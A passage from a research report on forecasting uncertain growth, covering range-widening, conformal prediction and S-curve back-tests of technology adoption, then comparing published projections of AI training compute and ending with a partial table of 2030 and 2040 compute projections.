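| 40 years | 6.1 | 61 | 310 | 0.7 times as wide |

If both models had the same median, the widened 90% range would contain 99% of outcomes at 5 years but only 76% at 40 years. This mismatch occurs because the constant-rate formula has no drift term to enlarge.

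In practice, a forecaster would probably have to choose the factor from shorter forecasts. Matching the two models at 10 years requires a factor of only 1.7. Using 1.7 at 20 years gives a 90% factor of 5.9 instead of 10.7, and the range would contain 78% of outcomes.

### What widening leaves uncorrected

Even a range of the right width can have the wrong centre. Suppose growth in the running example averaged 0.40 in the first ten years and 0.30 in the last ten. The constant-rate model uses the average of 0.35 and forecasts a 1,100-fold improvement. A Kalman filter, which gives recent years more weight, estimates today's rate at about 0.31 and forecasts about 530-fold. Widening the constant-rate forecast makes it more likely to include the outcome, but leaves its median at about twice the Kalman filter's.

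Multiplying the standard deviation also leaves the distribution symmetric in logarithms, which is a poor fit if the main danger is a permanent slowdown. In the earlier example where the first break halves the growth rate, the 90% range ran from about 30-fold to 2,000-fold. A symmetric range centred on 1,100-fold that reaches down to 30-fold would also reach up to about 40,000-fold.

Widening a forecast can also make its path from year to year less realistic. If a forecaster simulates paths from the constant-rate model and stretches their distance from the median by a factor of 2.28, yearly changes become more erratic, and the chance that performance falls in a given year rises from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 15. With a drifting rate, the extra uncertainty comes mostly from long periods of unusually fast or slow growth, which would matter more than yearly swings to someone planning a factory.

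### Ranges built from past errors

Energy projections offer a long record of past errors. The US Energy Information Administration publishes a yearly outlook with a main projection and several scenarios, but no probabilities. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) used errors from 1985 to 2002 to build ranges for 18 quantities, such as oil prices and electricity sales, then tested the ranges on the outlooks for 2003 to 2014.

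The official scenarios were a poor guide to uncertainty. On average, the range from the lowest scenario to the highest contained only 14% of the actual values. A bell curve centred on the main projection, with a standard deviation taken from past errors, did much better and was the best of four methods for 9 of the 18 quantities.

Correcting the central projection was harder. Kaack and colleagues tried shifting it by the median past error, but this made it less accurate for most quantities because past bias did not reliably continue. For 10 of the 18 quantities, the official projection was less accurate than assuming the latest value would stay the same.

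The ranking of methods relied on forecasts two to nine years ahead. With about 30 yearly outlooks, a forecaster would have only about ten errors at a 20-year horizon, nearly all from overlapping periods. Kaack and colleagues also warn that the errors probably change in character over time, because the agency revises its models and because technology, markets and regulations change.

A forecaster who has few errors at one horizon can also use errors from neighbouring horizons. Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, had 1,307 errors from forecasts of German economic growth, spread over 525 horizons, or about 2.5 per horizon. They fitted smooth curves in which uncertainty increases with the horizon and then levels off, and the resulting ranges had close to their stated coverage.

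Their forecasts looked at most two years ahead, and each was for growth in a single calendar year. Levelling off makes sense there, because a forecaster knows little about a year's growth either 18 or 24 months ahead. It would be a serious mistake when forecasting the level of a technology, because permanent shocks keep adding up. Borrowing from other horizons works only if the forecaster knows roughly what shape the curve should have.

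### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also builds ranges from past errors, but it comes with a mathematical guarantee of coverage that doesn't require a correct model or a bell-shaped distribution. In the basic version, the forecaster fits a model to part of the data and measures its errors on the rest. If there are 99 errors, the forecaster sorts them from smallest to largest and uses the size of the 90th as the distance from the central forecast to each end of the range. If the next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, the next outcome has a 90% chance of falling inside the range.

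This argument requires exchangeability, meaning the errors are equally likely to occur in any order. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) explains that time series usually violate this condition. When forecasts overlap, 99 errors may amount to only a few independent ones. If the trend changes, later errors come from a different distribution than earlier ones.

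In any case, long horizons leave too few past errors to calibrate a range. A 90% range needs at least nine, because with fewer, even a range as wide as the largest past error can't be relied on to cover 90% of outcomes. If the forecaster in the running example estimates the growth rate from five yearly changes, the record allows 11 back-test forecasts at 5 years, six at 10 years and none at 20.

Some methods avoid this problem by treating each series in a large collection as one independent case. Farmer and Lafond's data include 20-year forecasts for nine technologies, which is just enough for a 90% range. With one error per technology, that range would extend as far as the largest of the nine errors. The guarantee would still require a new technology to be exchangeable with those nine, several of which had causes in common.

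Researchers have developed other remedies, such as giving more weight to relevant past errors or adjusting the target coverage after each hit or miss. Adjustment works best when outcomes arrive quickly, and someone making 20-year forecasts would wait 20 years for the first correction. In *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, Sabashvili (2026) compared several approaches on a large set of monthly sales data. A multi-step version of the basic method reached 90% coverage most efficiently, but sales data provide far more completed forecasts than technology records do.

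*Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) partly addresses the problem of paths by rescaling errors at different horizons so that a single region can cover the whole future path with a stated probability. Its theory assumes the series is stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour stays the same over time. A technology's yearly changes could meet this assumption if its growth rate is constant, but not if the rate drifts or falls permanently.

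### Adoption curves for 120 technologies

The methods so far have lacked long-range tests on many technologies. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis, provides such a test for adoption, measured for example by the length of railways or the number of mobile phones in use. Adoption typically follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off.

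In Wagenvoort's model, the growth rate depends on how close adoption is to its final level:

growth rate = *k*[1 − (*Y*/*L*)^*β*]

Here *Y* is current adoption, *L* is the final level and *k* is the initial growth rate. Wagenvoort set *β* to 2/3 for every technology. Growth is then nearly exponential at first. The growth rate falls to 78% of its initial value when adoption reaches a tenth of its final level, and to 37% when adoption reaches half. The model also includes random, autocorrelated deviations from the curve.

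Wagenvoort started with 1,362 time series and kept 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones. With the data rescaled for differences in size, timing and speed, one curve explained 93% of the variation. Much of that fit relies on hindsight, since a forecaster doesn't know the final level in advance.

For the back-test, Wagenvoort forecast each technology from the points where it had reached 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of its final level. A Bayesian method estimated the final level, growth rate, timing and volatility from the data up to each point. At the 5% point, 68 technologies had enough data.

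From there, the median forecast was typically off by a factor of 2.8 when adoption reached half its final level, and by 2.4 at the final level. This is somewhat worse than the factor of two in the thesis's summary, but some of these forecasts extended as far as 100 years ahead.

The forecast ranges were too narrow, mostly at the upper end, so adoption rose above them too often. Wagenvoort attributes part of this to estimates of the initial growth rate, which were typically about 25% too low when based on early data.

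### A widening that keeps the median

Wagenvoort's correction leaves the median, *m*, unchanged and moves every other value, *y*, in the forecast distribution:

widened value = *m*(*y*/*m*)^*w* if *y* is above the median

widened value = *m*(*y*/*m*)^√*w* if *y* is below it

On a log scale, this multiplies distances above the median by *w* and distances below it by √*w*. The upper side stretches more because the original forecasts were more overconfident there.

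Wagenvoort chose the *w* that minimised the largest gap between the distribution of the probability integral transform values and an even spread. A gap of 30 points could mean, for example, that 50% of outcomes fell below a level that should have had only 20% below it. The last column of the table shows the gap when Wagenvoort excluded the technology being forecast from the data used to fit *w*.

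| Share of final level at forecast | *w* | Gap before widening | Gap after widening | Gap with each technology left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.93 | 29.6 points | 14.2 | 14.5 |
| 10% | 2.72 | 21.6 | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| 25% | 3.58 | 21.5 | 13.7 | 13.9 |
| 50% | 1.73 | 17.3 | 12.2 | 12.1 |

For a new technology, the forecaster uses the same Bayesian fit to estimate how much of its final level the technology has reached, then interpolates between these values of *w*. Widening reduced the gap at every stage, by about half for the earlier forecasts, but did not remove it.

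The left-out results are almost identical to the originals, so the improvement does not depend on any one technology. However, this check covers only the last step of the method. Wagenvoort had already used the full dataset to choose *β*, the autocorrelation and the square root in the formula, and to inform the starting distributions.

Another check used simulated technologies that followed the S-curve model exactly. Forecasts made when these technologies had reached 5% of their final level needed a *w* of only 1.13, where 1 means no widening, compared with 1.93 for real technologies. The forecasting procedure therefore works almost as intended when the model is correct, and most of the widening compensates for the ways real technologies depart from the model. The simulation cannot show whether future technologies will depart from it by the same amount.

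Widening helped much less with the Gompertz curve, an older S-curve whose early forecasts were typically about half the actual outcome. The best *w*, 5.14, reduced the gap only from 60 points to 38, because widening the distribution did not move its median.

The fitted values also only partly corrected the ranges for a related question. Wagenvoort took each technology's final level as known and used data up to 10% of that level to forecast the year it would reach half. The 90% ranges contained 45% of outcomes before widening and 76% after.

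### Where the adoption back-test may not apply

All 120 technologies had reached at least 80% of their estimated final level. Wagenvoort needed complete curves to score the forecasts, but someone forecasting a young technology does not know whether it will mature. The sample excludes technologies that failed early and those that had not visibly levelled off, such as satellite launches. Adding back 34 excluded series changed *w* only slightly, but those series had also passed the earlier test for maturity.

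The model can also have the wrong structure. In 30-year back-tests, actual energy production from gas and hydropower rose above the forecast ranges even after widening. Their shares of the energy market had levelled off or nearly levelled off, but the market itself kept growing by about 2% a year, while the model used a fixed final level. A version with a growing final level captured the outcomes well without any widening.

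The forecast for nuclear power failed in a different way. The median forecast from 1974 for 2024 was about 11,000 terawatt-hours, more than four times the actual figure of about 2,500. The outcome was still inside the widened 95% range, near its lower end. The range was wide enough to include the effects of accidents and new regulation, but anyone who planned around the median would have expected far too much nuclear power.

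### Solar and wind in 2050

Wagenvoort applied the method to solar and wind power, which were not among the 120 technologies. For solar capacity in 2050, the original 90% range was 21 to 187 terawatts, with a median of about 76. The upper end was 2.46 times the median, and 2.46^1.93 is about 5.7, so widening raised the upper end to about 430 terawatts. The lower end fell to 13 terawatts.

The thesis also forecasts useful energy, the energy left after losses in delivery and use. It gives these figures in petawatt-hours a year, with widened ranges:

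| Technology | 2024 | Median for 2050 | 90% range for 2050 | Estimated share of final level in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 1.9 | 80 | 13 to 470 | 2.2% |
| Wind | About 2 | 5 | 4 to 17 | 43% |

Solar's range is much wider because its growth is still almost indistinguishable from exponential, which gives little information about where it will level off. The estimate of the final level therefore depends heavily on the prior. A more pessimistic prior lowered the median for 2050 from 80 to 63.

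The top of the solar range is nearly six times the useful energy the world consumes today. Wagenvoort acknowledges that the correction may stretch the upper end too far for a technology at such an early stage. But a back-test of solar from 2010 was too pessimistic. All the outcomes up to 2024 fell in the upper part of the widened 95% range, and the last was only just inside it.

A later version of the study suggests that the width of the range is less certain than the median. That version, *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, August 2026), gave solar a median of about 85 petawatt-hours and a 90% range of 18 to 290. The median was about 6% higher than in the earlier version, while the upper end of the range was more than a third lower. The range for wind stayed the same.

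### When widening is defensible

Widening is easiest to defend when the forecaster has errors from many separate cases, made with the same method and at about the same horizon. A ten-year cost forecast for an ordinary technology comes reasonably close to meeting these conditions. Farmer and Lafond found that typical forecast errors were about 1.4 times as large as the constant-rate model predicted, and a forecaster could widen a similar range by that factor.

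The same factor has much less support at 40 years, since their back-test stopped at 20. For longer horizons, it is better to model the likely cause of the extra error first, for example by letting the growth rate drift or break, and then widen the forecast to cover whatever misfit remains in back-tests. This at least makes the assumption about longer horizons explicit.

Before widening the range, a forecaster should check whether past outcomes fell mostly on one side of the median. If so, the model may need a different trend or a growing final level, as it did for gas and hydropower. Shifting the median by its average past error is riskier because such a bias may not last, as the energy outlooks showed.

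A widened range may be good enough for a decision that depends on the cost in a single year, but it is less suitable for deciding when to build, because that depends on how the cost changes over time.

A forecaster with no relevant errors to work from can still widen the range by judgement and check what the result implies about growth. In the running example, the widened 90% factor of 61 at 40 years corresponds to average growth between 0.25 and 0.45 a year. If the chance of an average below 0.25 seems greater than 1 in 20, the lower end of the range is still too high.

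## How do projections of AI compute handle uncertain growth?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Forecasters usually project it by multiplying spending on the training run by the number of operations a dollar buys. The growth rates of these two inputs add together, so a projection of compute includes the uncertainty in both. Most published projections fix the growth rates, change them on a set schedule, or draw them once at random. Few let growth vary randomly from year to year.

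### Fixed growth in Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 report on biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, defined as AI that would change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. She compared the compute available each year with the compute such a system would need, which she estimated from six biological comparisons, such as the computation in a human brain.

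Almost all the uncertainty in the model is about this requirement, which spans more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. The growth rates are fixed numbers. In the spending path in *Who’s right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025. This cost doubles every two years until 2040, then grows more slowly towards a limit of 1% of GDP. Computing prices halve every 2.5 years. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every 2 to 3.5 years.

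Together, these rates make effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, grow 2.3- to 2.6-fold a year after 2025, or tenfold in about two and a half years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports a comparison by John Crox, who used figures from the research organisation Epoch AI to put the real growth at 10.7-fold a year, or tenfold in about one year. The largest error was in the forecast for algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of 30%.

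In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn objected that Cotra's halving times were single numbers and thought they should ideally be distributions that change over time. Hobbhahn did not build such a model, but added the missing uncertainty by judgement afterwards, which is a form of widening.

### Rates drawn once in Epoch AI's Direct Approach

In 2023, Epoch AI published a model that also forecasts transformative AI but treats growth rates as uncertain. Each simulation draws growth rates for spending, algorithmic progress and gains from specialised hardware, and keeps them constant throughout. Spending starts at $61 million in 2023 and grows by 146% to 246% a year (an 80% range).

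A limit eventually slows this growth. Each simulation draws the largest share of world output that developers would spend on one training run, with an 80% range of 0.0137% to 1.46%. If *v* is what spending would be without a limit and *L* is the limit, then:

spending = *L*(1 − e^(−*v*/*L*))

Spending is almost equal to *v* when *v* is small, but only 63% of the limit, *L*, when *v* equals *L*. At the central growth rate, *v* would reach the low end of the range of limits around 2028 and the high end in the early 2030s. Within each simulation, growth therefore changes only by slowing smoothly as spending approaches the limit, so no simulation includes a two-year pause followed by a recovery.

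The choice of data affected the projections more than the random draws did. Until October 2023, the model used spending growth of 34% to 91% a year, based on the largest training runs. Epoch AI then switched to the trend for all significant runs, which gave a range that did not overlap with the old one. Before any limit is applied, spending projected from the central rates of the two ranges differs by a factor of 20 after five years, compared with a factor of 5.5 for the two ends of the new range.

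### Forecasts of models above a compute threshold

Some regulations apply only to AI models trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed such thresholds. Its estimate for 10^25 operations is 165 models by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306.

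In their model, total compute for AI grows at a median of 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of 3.4-fold (three quarters of the weight) and 6.3-fold (one quarter). They add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the growth factor, but do not specify whether each simulation draws it once or every year. After four years, 90% of simulations would have total compute within a factor of about 2.2 of the median if they draw the noise once, or 1.5 if they draw it yearly. After 20 years, these factors would be 55 and 2.5, respectively.

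Either way, the noise can hardly explain the disagreement between the two sources. The higher estimate is more than four standard deviations above 4.1, and over four years the two estimates differ by a factor of 12. Kumar and Manning do show results for other weights, with medians between 150 and 195 models.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses three investment scenarios, in which the hardware for the largest training run costs $30 billion, $200 billion or $1 trillion by 2030. Each scenario has a fixed investment path, and its 80% range reflects only uncertainty about hardware, the length of training runs and how compute is spread across models. The paper doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios, so nobody will be able to check their coverage.

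The projected number of models can fall within a narrow range even when projected compute varies widely. Investment in 2030 differs by a factor of 33 between the lowest and highest scenarios. The number of models above 10^26 differs by a factor of only about nine, from 61 to 528, even though the scenarios also assume different numbers of new models each year. By 2030, the largest training runs in every scenario are far above this threshold, so making them even larger adds few models to the count.

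Both groups compared their models with past data. Kumar and Manning's 90% ranges contained all 24 of the values they checked for 2020–2023, but they had fitted the model to data from 2017–2023, so this was not a true back-test. Epoch AI did run one. Its forecasts of the number of new models in 2024 were off by an average of five across four thresholds when it used data up to 2022, and by 8.5 when it used data up to 2019. This back-test extended the past compute trend directly, so it did not test the investment scenarios.

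### Growth that follows a schedule

Romeo Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, was one of Kumar and Manning's two sources. As they describe it, each year the stock of AI chips grows 1.35-fold, chips become 1.65 times as efficient, and the share of this capacity that developers use grows 1.5-fold. Multiplying the three gives total growth of about 3.4-fold a year.

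This rate is fixed, but the share of compute used for training follows a schedule. It stays at 40% in 2025 and 2026, then falls from 30% to 20% during 2027 as AI systems do more of the work. Training compute therefore grows only about 2.3-fold that year. Kumar and Manning thought 20% was too aggressive and kept the share at 30% in 2028.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied what would happen if compute grew more slowly. They used OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported in the press, and assumed that computing prices would keep falling at their 2018–2025 rate. In their projection, which has no random variation, compute growth slows from about 2028 and stays at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030.

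They then estimated the effect on AI's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. Length is measured by how long the task takes a person. In their model, better algorithms come from experiments that also need compute, so slower compute growth slows progress both directly and by slowing the improvement of algorithms. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. With the slowdown, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 under the old trend. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

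These results depend on their assumption that AI cannot speed up algorithmic research without more compute. They call the scenario primarily illustrative and offer a web tool where users can enter other compute paths. A forecaster could assign probabilities to the fast and slow paths, as in a regime-switching model, to get a forecast distribution instead of two separate dates.

### What drawing a rate once leaves out

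The variance formula for a drifting growth rate has three terms: one for future yearly shocks, one for error in today's estimated rate and one for later changes in the rate. Projections that use a fixed rate or a preset schedule of rates include none of these terms, although a schedule can improve the central forecast. Drawing a rate once and holding it includes only the error in today's estimate, while drawing independent noise each year includes only the yearly shocks.

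| Projection | How growth in compute changes | Terms included |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Fixed, then slows towards limits | None |
| Epoch AI, Direct Approach | Drawn once and held, then slows towards limits | Second |
| Kumar and Manning | Random around 4.1-fold, with a scheduled training share | First or second |
| Epoch AI, thresholds | Scheduled investment, uncertain hardware progress | Second, for hardware |
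| *AI 2027*, central path | Fixed total growth, scheduled training share | None |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Scheduled slowdown | None |

In the running example, with a volatility of 0.10 and yearly rate steps of 0.02, the standard deviation of today's estimated rate is 0.047. A forecaster who only draws the rate once from that distribution leaves out the other two terms.

| Horizon | 90% factor, rate drawn once | 90% factor, all three terms | Actual coverage of the first range |
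|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.5 | 1.8 | 74% |
| 10 years | 2.2 | 3.0 | 76% |
| 20 years | 4.7 | 10.7 | 72% |
| 40 years | 22 | 310 | 62% |

The forecaster could compensate by drawing from a wider distribution. A standard deviation of 0.072 would give the right range at 20 years, but at 40 years the factor would be about 110 instead of 310, because the second term grows with the square of the horizon and the third with its cube.

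Drawing the growth rate only once per simulation also makes the simulated paths too predictable. If growth is slow for the first five years of a simulation, it stays slow, so a few years of data would nearly determine the long-range forecast. In reality, a slow start could come from temporary shocks or from a growth rate that later recovers.

### Why modellers keep growth simple

Forecasters have good reasons to keep their assumptions simple. Epoch AI built its threshold scenarios around inputs that readers can interpret and that have historical data behind them. It left out algorithmic progress because there was little evidence of how such progress affects investment. Kumar and Manning often had only six data points for setting a range, far too few to estimate how a growth rate drifts. The Direct Approach also states that its results show what trend extrapolation implies, not its authors'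 overall view.

Leaving out drift matters little in short forecasts. In the running example, later changes in the growth rate cause about 10% of the error variance after five years, 48% after 20 years and 68% after 40. Leaving them out is therefore easier to defend in the threshold forecasts, which focus on the years up to 2028 or 2030, than in Cotra's model or the Direct Approach, which run to 2100.

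Leaving out yearly shocks is harder to justify. They add only one number to the model, and in the running example they cause over 40% of the variance after five years. AI's record contains such shocks. Kumar and Manning's largest listed model for 2023 is Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 operations, while their largest for 2024 is GPT-4o, at only 3.8 × 10^25. In February 2025, Grok-3 became the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26. These figures are estimates with some error, but smooth growth of four- to fivefold a year would not include such a pause.

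Epoch AI notes that high investment could speed up hardware progress, an effect that its threshold model leaves out. If spending and hardware performance tend to grow quickly together, drawing their growth rates independently makes the projected range for compute too narrow.

### OpenAI's 2018 trend as a back-test

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, compared with about every two years before then. Training AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet. OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years, but warned that past trends could not show how long it would last.

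*Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) points out that the earlier estimate rested on only about 15 data points. Its larger dataset gave a doubling time of 5.7 months between 2012 and 2022, or growth of about 4.3-fold a year. Later estimates for the past decade are similar, at four- to fivefold a year.

Some observers thought growth in AI compute had nearly stopped. The blog post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021) counted less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the three years before. But commenters pointed to an earlier estimate for one model, AlphaStar, that was more than ten times as high as the post's and would have kept growth close to the earlier trend. Because there were so few very large training runs, one disputed estimate could change the conclusion about whether the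 trend had broken.

Gemini Ultra provides a simple test of OpenAI's trend. By OpenAI's figures, AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 operations and AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as many, or about 1.5 × 10^23. A forecaster who started from AlphaGo Zero at the end of 2017 and extended the 3.4-month doubling time for six years would have predicted 3.5 × 10^29 operations for the end of 2023. Gemini Ultra took 5 × 10^25, so the forecast would have been too high by a factor of about 7,000.

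A constant-rate model would probably have missed this outcome even with a range around the trend. With five past yearly changes and a six-year horizon, the standard deviation of the forecast error is 3.6 times the volatility. The 90% range would have included Gemini Ultra's compute only if the volatility were about 1.5 or more, meaning a typical yearly shock would multiply or divide compute by more than four.

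Part of the error came from starting at AlphaGo Zero, which used an unusually large amount of compute for its time. Kumar and Manning exclude the AlphaGo models from their data as outliers. Even with the 5.7-month doubling time that researchers found later, a forecast starting from AlphaGo Zero would have been about 19 times too high. Between AlexNet and Gemini Ultra, compute grew about fivefold a year on average, close to the trend in the larger datasets.

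### Spending and hardware up to 2026

Later projections did better on spending. Comparing them with real hardware requires converting the cost of a computer cluster into the cost of one training run. Epoch AI assumes that hardware loses 36% of its value each year and that a large run lasts about 100 days, so a run uses up about 11.5% of the purchase price. The leading clusters of early 2025 cost $3 billion to $4 billion, and Epoch AI estimated that a cluster due in mid-2026 would cost about $17 billion. The table leaves out the cost of electricity and staff.

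| Source | Cost of largest run, 2025 | Cost of largest run, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | $1 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Direct Approach, growth range before October 2023 | $110 million to $220 million | $150 million to $430 million |
| Direct Approach, revised growth range | $370 million to $730 million | $0.9 billion to $2.5 billion |
| Rough estimate from cluster costs | $350 million to $460 million | $2 billion, if built as planned |

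Cotra's projection for 2026 was close, which supports Astral Codex Ten's judgement that it did well on spending. But it was too high for 2025 and too low for 2026, because real spending started lower and grew much faster than the projected 1.4-fold a year. If spending keeps growing faster than projected, the gap will widen. The revised Direct Approach range was about right in both years, while the original was too low. This comparison covers only two years and one input, and the 2026 figure comes from a construction plan.

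Hardware prices were also fairly close to Cotra's projection that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 operations in 2025. The Direct Approach uses the same figure for 2023, so the improvement came about two years early. At Cotra's rate of progress, this means the projection was off by a factor of 1.7.

Forecasts of how many AI models will exceed a given level of training compute can soon be checked for the first time. Kumar and Manning expect 24 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026, with a 90% range of 12 to 38, and Epoch AI's median scenario has about 30. A reliable count will take longer, because details of new models often appear months after release.

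Chip deliveries in 2026 show how uneven growth can be. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, a type of AI chip, doubled in total computing power between the second and third quarters. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and more powerful chips accounted for the rest of the increase. If that growth continued for a year, the computing power shipped per quarter would increase 16-fold. But one supplier's shipments may change far more abruptly than the world's total stock of chips.

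### Recent errors in forecasts of capabilities and revenue

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most had been too low. Todd had predicted that AI would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult math test, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 94% by September. Revenue also grew faster than most people expected. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that by July.

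Todd blames part of the error on uncertainty about whether the faster rate of progress after 2024 would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the faster rate continued. Assigning some probability to each rate would have shown this uncertainty more clearly than a single number in between.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that most median forecasts for 2025 were fairly accurate. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where AI scored 20 percentage points higher than forecast.

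These results are weak grounds for raising compute forecasts. Better algorithms can improve test scores without larger training runs, and higher revenue lets companies spend more but does not determine how much of that spending goes to training. Past projections of compute and its inputs have also been both too high and too low. Extending OpenAI's 2018 trend greatly overestimated compute, while the original Direct Approach growth range underestimated spending.

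## What do the methods imply for AI compute in 2030 and 2040?

Training compute has grown much faster than any technology in the earlier back-tests, so errors in its growth rate compound faster too. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. Projections from the two ends of that range differ by a factor of about 8 after five years and 440 after fifteen.

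### How fast each part is growing

The table gives recent estimates from Epoch AI, mostly from its *Trends in AI* dashboard, dated November 2026, and the research behind it.

| Measure | Yearly growth | Growth rate | Period | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of leading training runs | 5-fold | 1.61 | Since 2020 | 4- to 6-fold |
| World stock of AI chips, by computing power | 3-fold | 1.10 | 2025 | None given |
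| AI chips sold each quarter, by computing power | 2.5-fold | 0.92 | Since 2024 | None given |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3-fold | 1.19 | August 2024 to May 2026 | 2.3- to 5.1-fold |
| Cost of a training run | 3.5-fold | 1.25 | Recent years | None given |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3-fold | 1.10 | Recent years | None given |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4-fold | 1.39 | Since 2023 | None given |
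| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 0.40 | 2023 to 2025 | 1.36- to 1.66-fold |
| Length of a training run | 1.4-fold | 0.34 | Since 2020 | 1.3- to 1.5-fold |

The range for data centres is only illustrative. Epoch AI produced it by randomly changing the estimated size and opening date of each site, then refitting the trend.

Several of these rates have changed recently. Sales of computing power grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the largest AI supercomputers doubled in performance every nine months between 2019 and 2025. The record for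 a single data centre has since doubled every seven months.

The projections below are for the largest training run. Its compute has grown faster than the world's stock of chips because the leading developers have taken a growing share of those chips and trained on them for longer. By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a common unit of AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers used less than half of the chips then in operation, so their share can still grow. Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving users, so the largest run can grow more slowly than a developer's total compute.

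### The inputs

The projections start from Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations in training, the most of any model with a public estimate. It came out in July 2025, so the forecasts for mid-2030 and mid-2040 are 5 and 15 years ahead. Developers have probably trained larger models since then without revealing how much compute they used. If compute grows fivefold a year, the largest run in December 2026 would use about 5 × 10^27 operations.

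The starting value is also uncertain. Epoch AI gives a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, a comparable model. An error in the starting value would shift every projection by the same factor.

The other measured inputs come from five record-setting training runs: AlexNet in 2012, GPT-3 in 2020, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra in 2023, and Grok 4. The list excludes the AlphaGo models, as does Epoch AI's preferred trend. Between AlexNet and Grok 4, compute grew about fivefold a year on average, the same as the trend since 2020. The differences in growth between successive records imply a volatility of about 0.3, but with only four intervals, anything from 0.2 to 0.9 is plausible.

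| Input | Value | Used for | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting compute | 5 × 10^26 | All | Estimate for Grok 4 |
| Growth rate | 1.61 | Constant rate, widening, fast regime | Measured |
| Estimation window | 13 yearly changes | Constant rate, widening, fast regime | Record since 2012 |
| Volatility | 0.30 | All | Rough estimate |
| Step size of the growth rate | 0.06 | Drifting rate | Judgement |
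| Yearly chance of a slowdown from mid-2027 | 25% | Regime switch | Judgement |
| Growth rate after the slowdown | 0.58, with standard deviation 0.20 | Regime switch | Judgement |
| Widening factor | 1.4 | Widening | Fitted to other technologies |

The step size, a fifth of the volatility as in the running example, may be too small. Epoch AI found that compute at the frontier grew 6.9-fold a year before mid-2020 and 4.2-fold a year after 2018. The growth rate therefore fell by 0.5 in about six years, more than three times the change that steps of 0.06 would typically produce in that time. But the size and date of the slowdown depend on which models Epoch AI includes.

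The slowdown in the regime-switching projection is permanent. One reason to expect a lasting slowdown is that developers cannot increase their share of the world's chips forever. In Epoch AI's example, two developers together have 20% of the world's AI compute. If their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the total. OpenAI's spending projections, which Whitfill and colleagues converted into compute, also keep up with the old trend only until about 2028.

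The slower rate of 0.58 means growth of about 1.8-fold a year. It combines the 49% yearly improvement in performance per dollar with the 20% yearly growth in spending that Epoch AI's median scenario assumes after 2030. The 90% range for this rate is 1.3- to 2.5-fold a year, and the upper end matches the current growth rate of chip sales.

### Four projections

| Method | Median, 2030 | 90% range, 2030 | Median, 2040 | 90% range, 2040 |
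|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1.6 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^29 to 6 × 10^30 | 1.5 × 10^37 | 9 × 10^35 to 3 × 10^38 |
| Drifting rate | 1.1 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^29 to 6 × 10^30 | 5 × 10^36 | 3 × 10^34 to 9 × 10^38 |
| Switch to slower growth | 5 × 10^29 | 3 × 10^28 to 4 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^32 | 1 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^36 |
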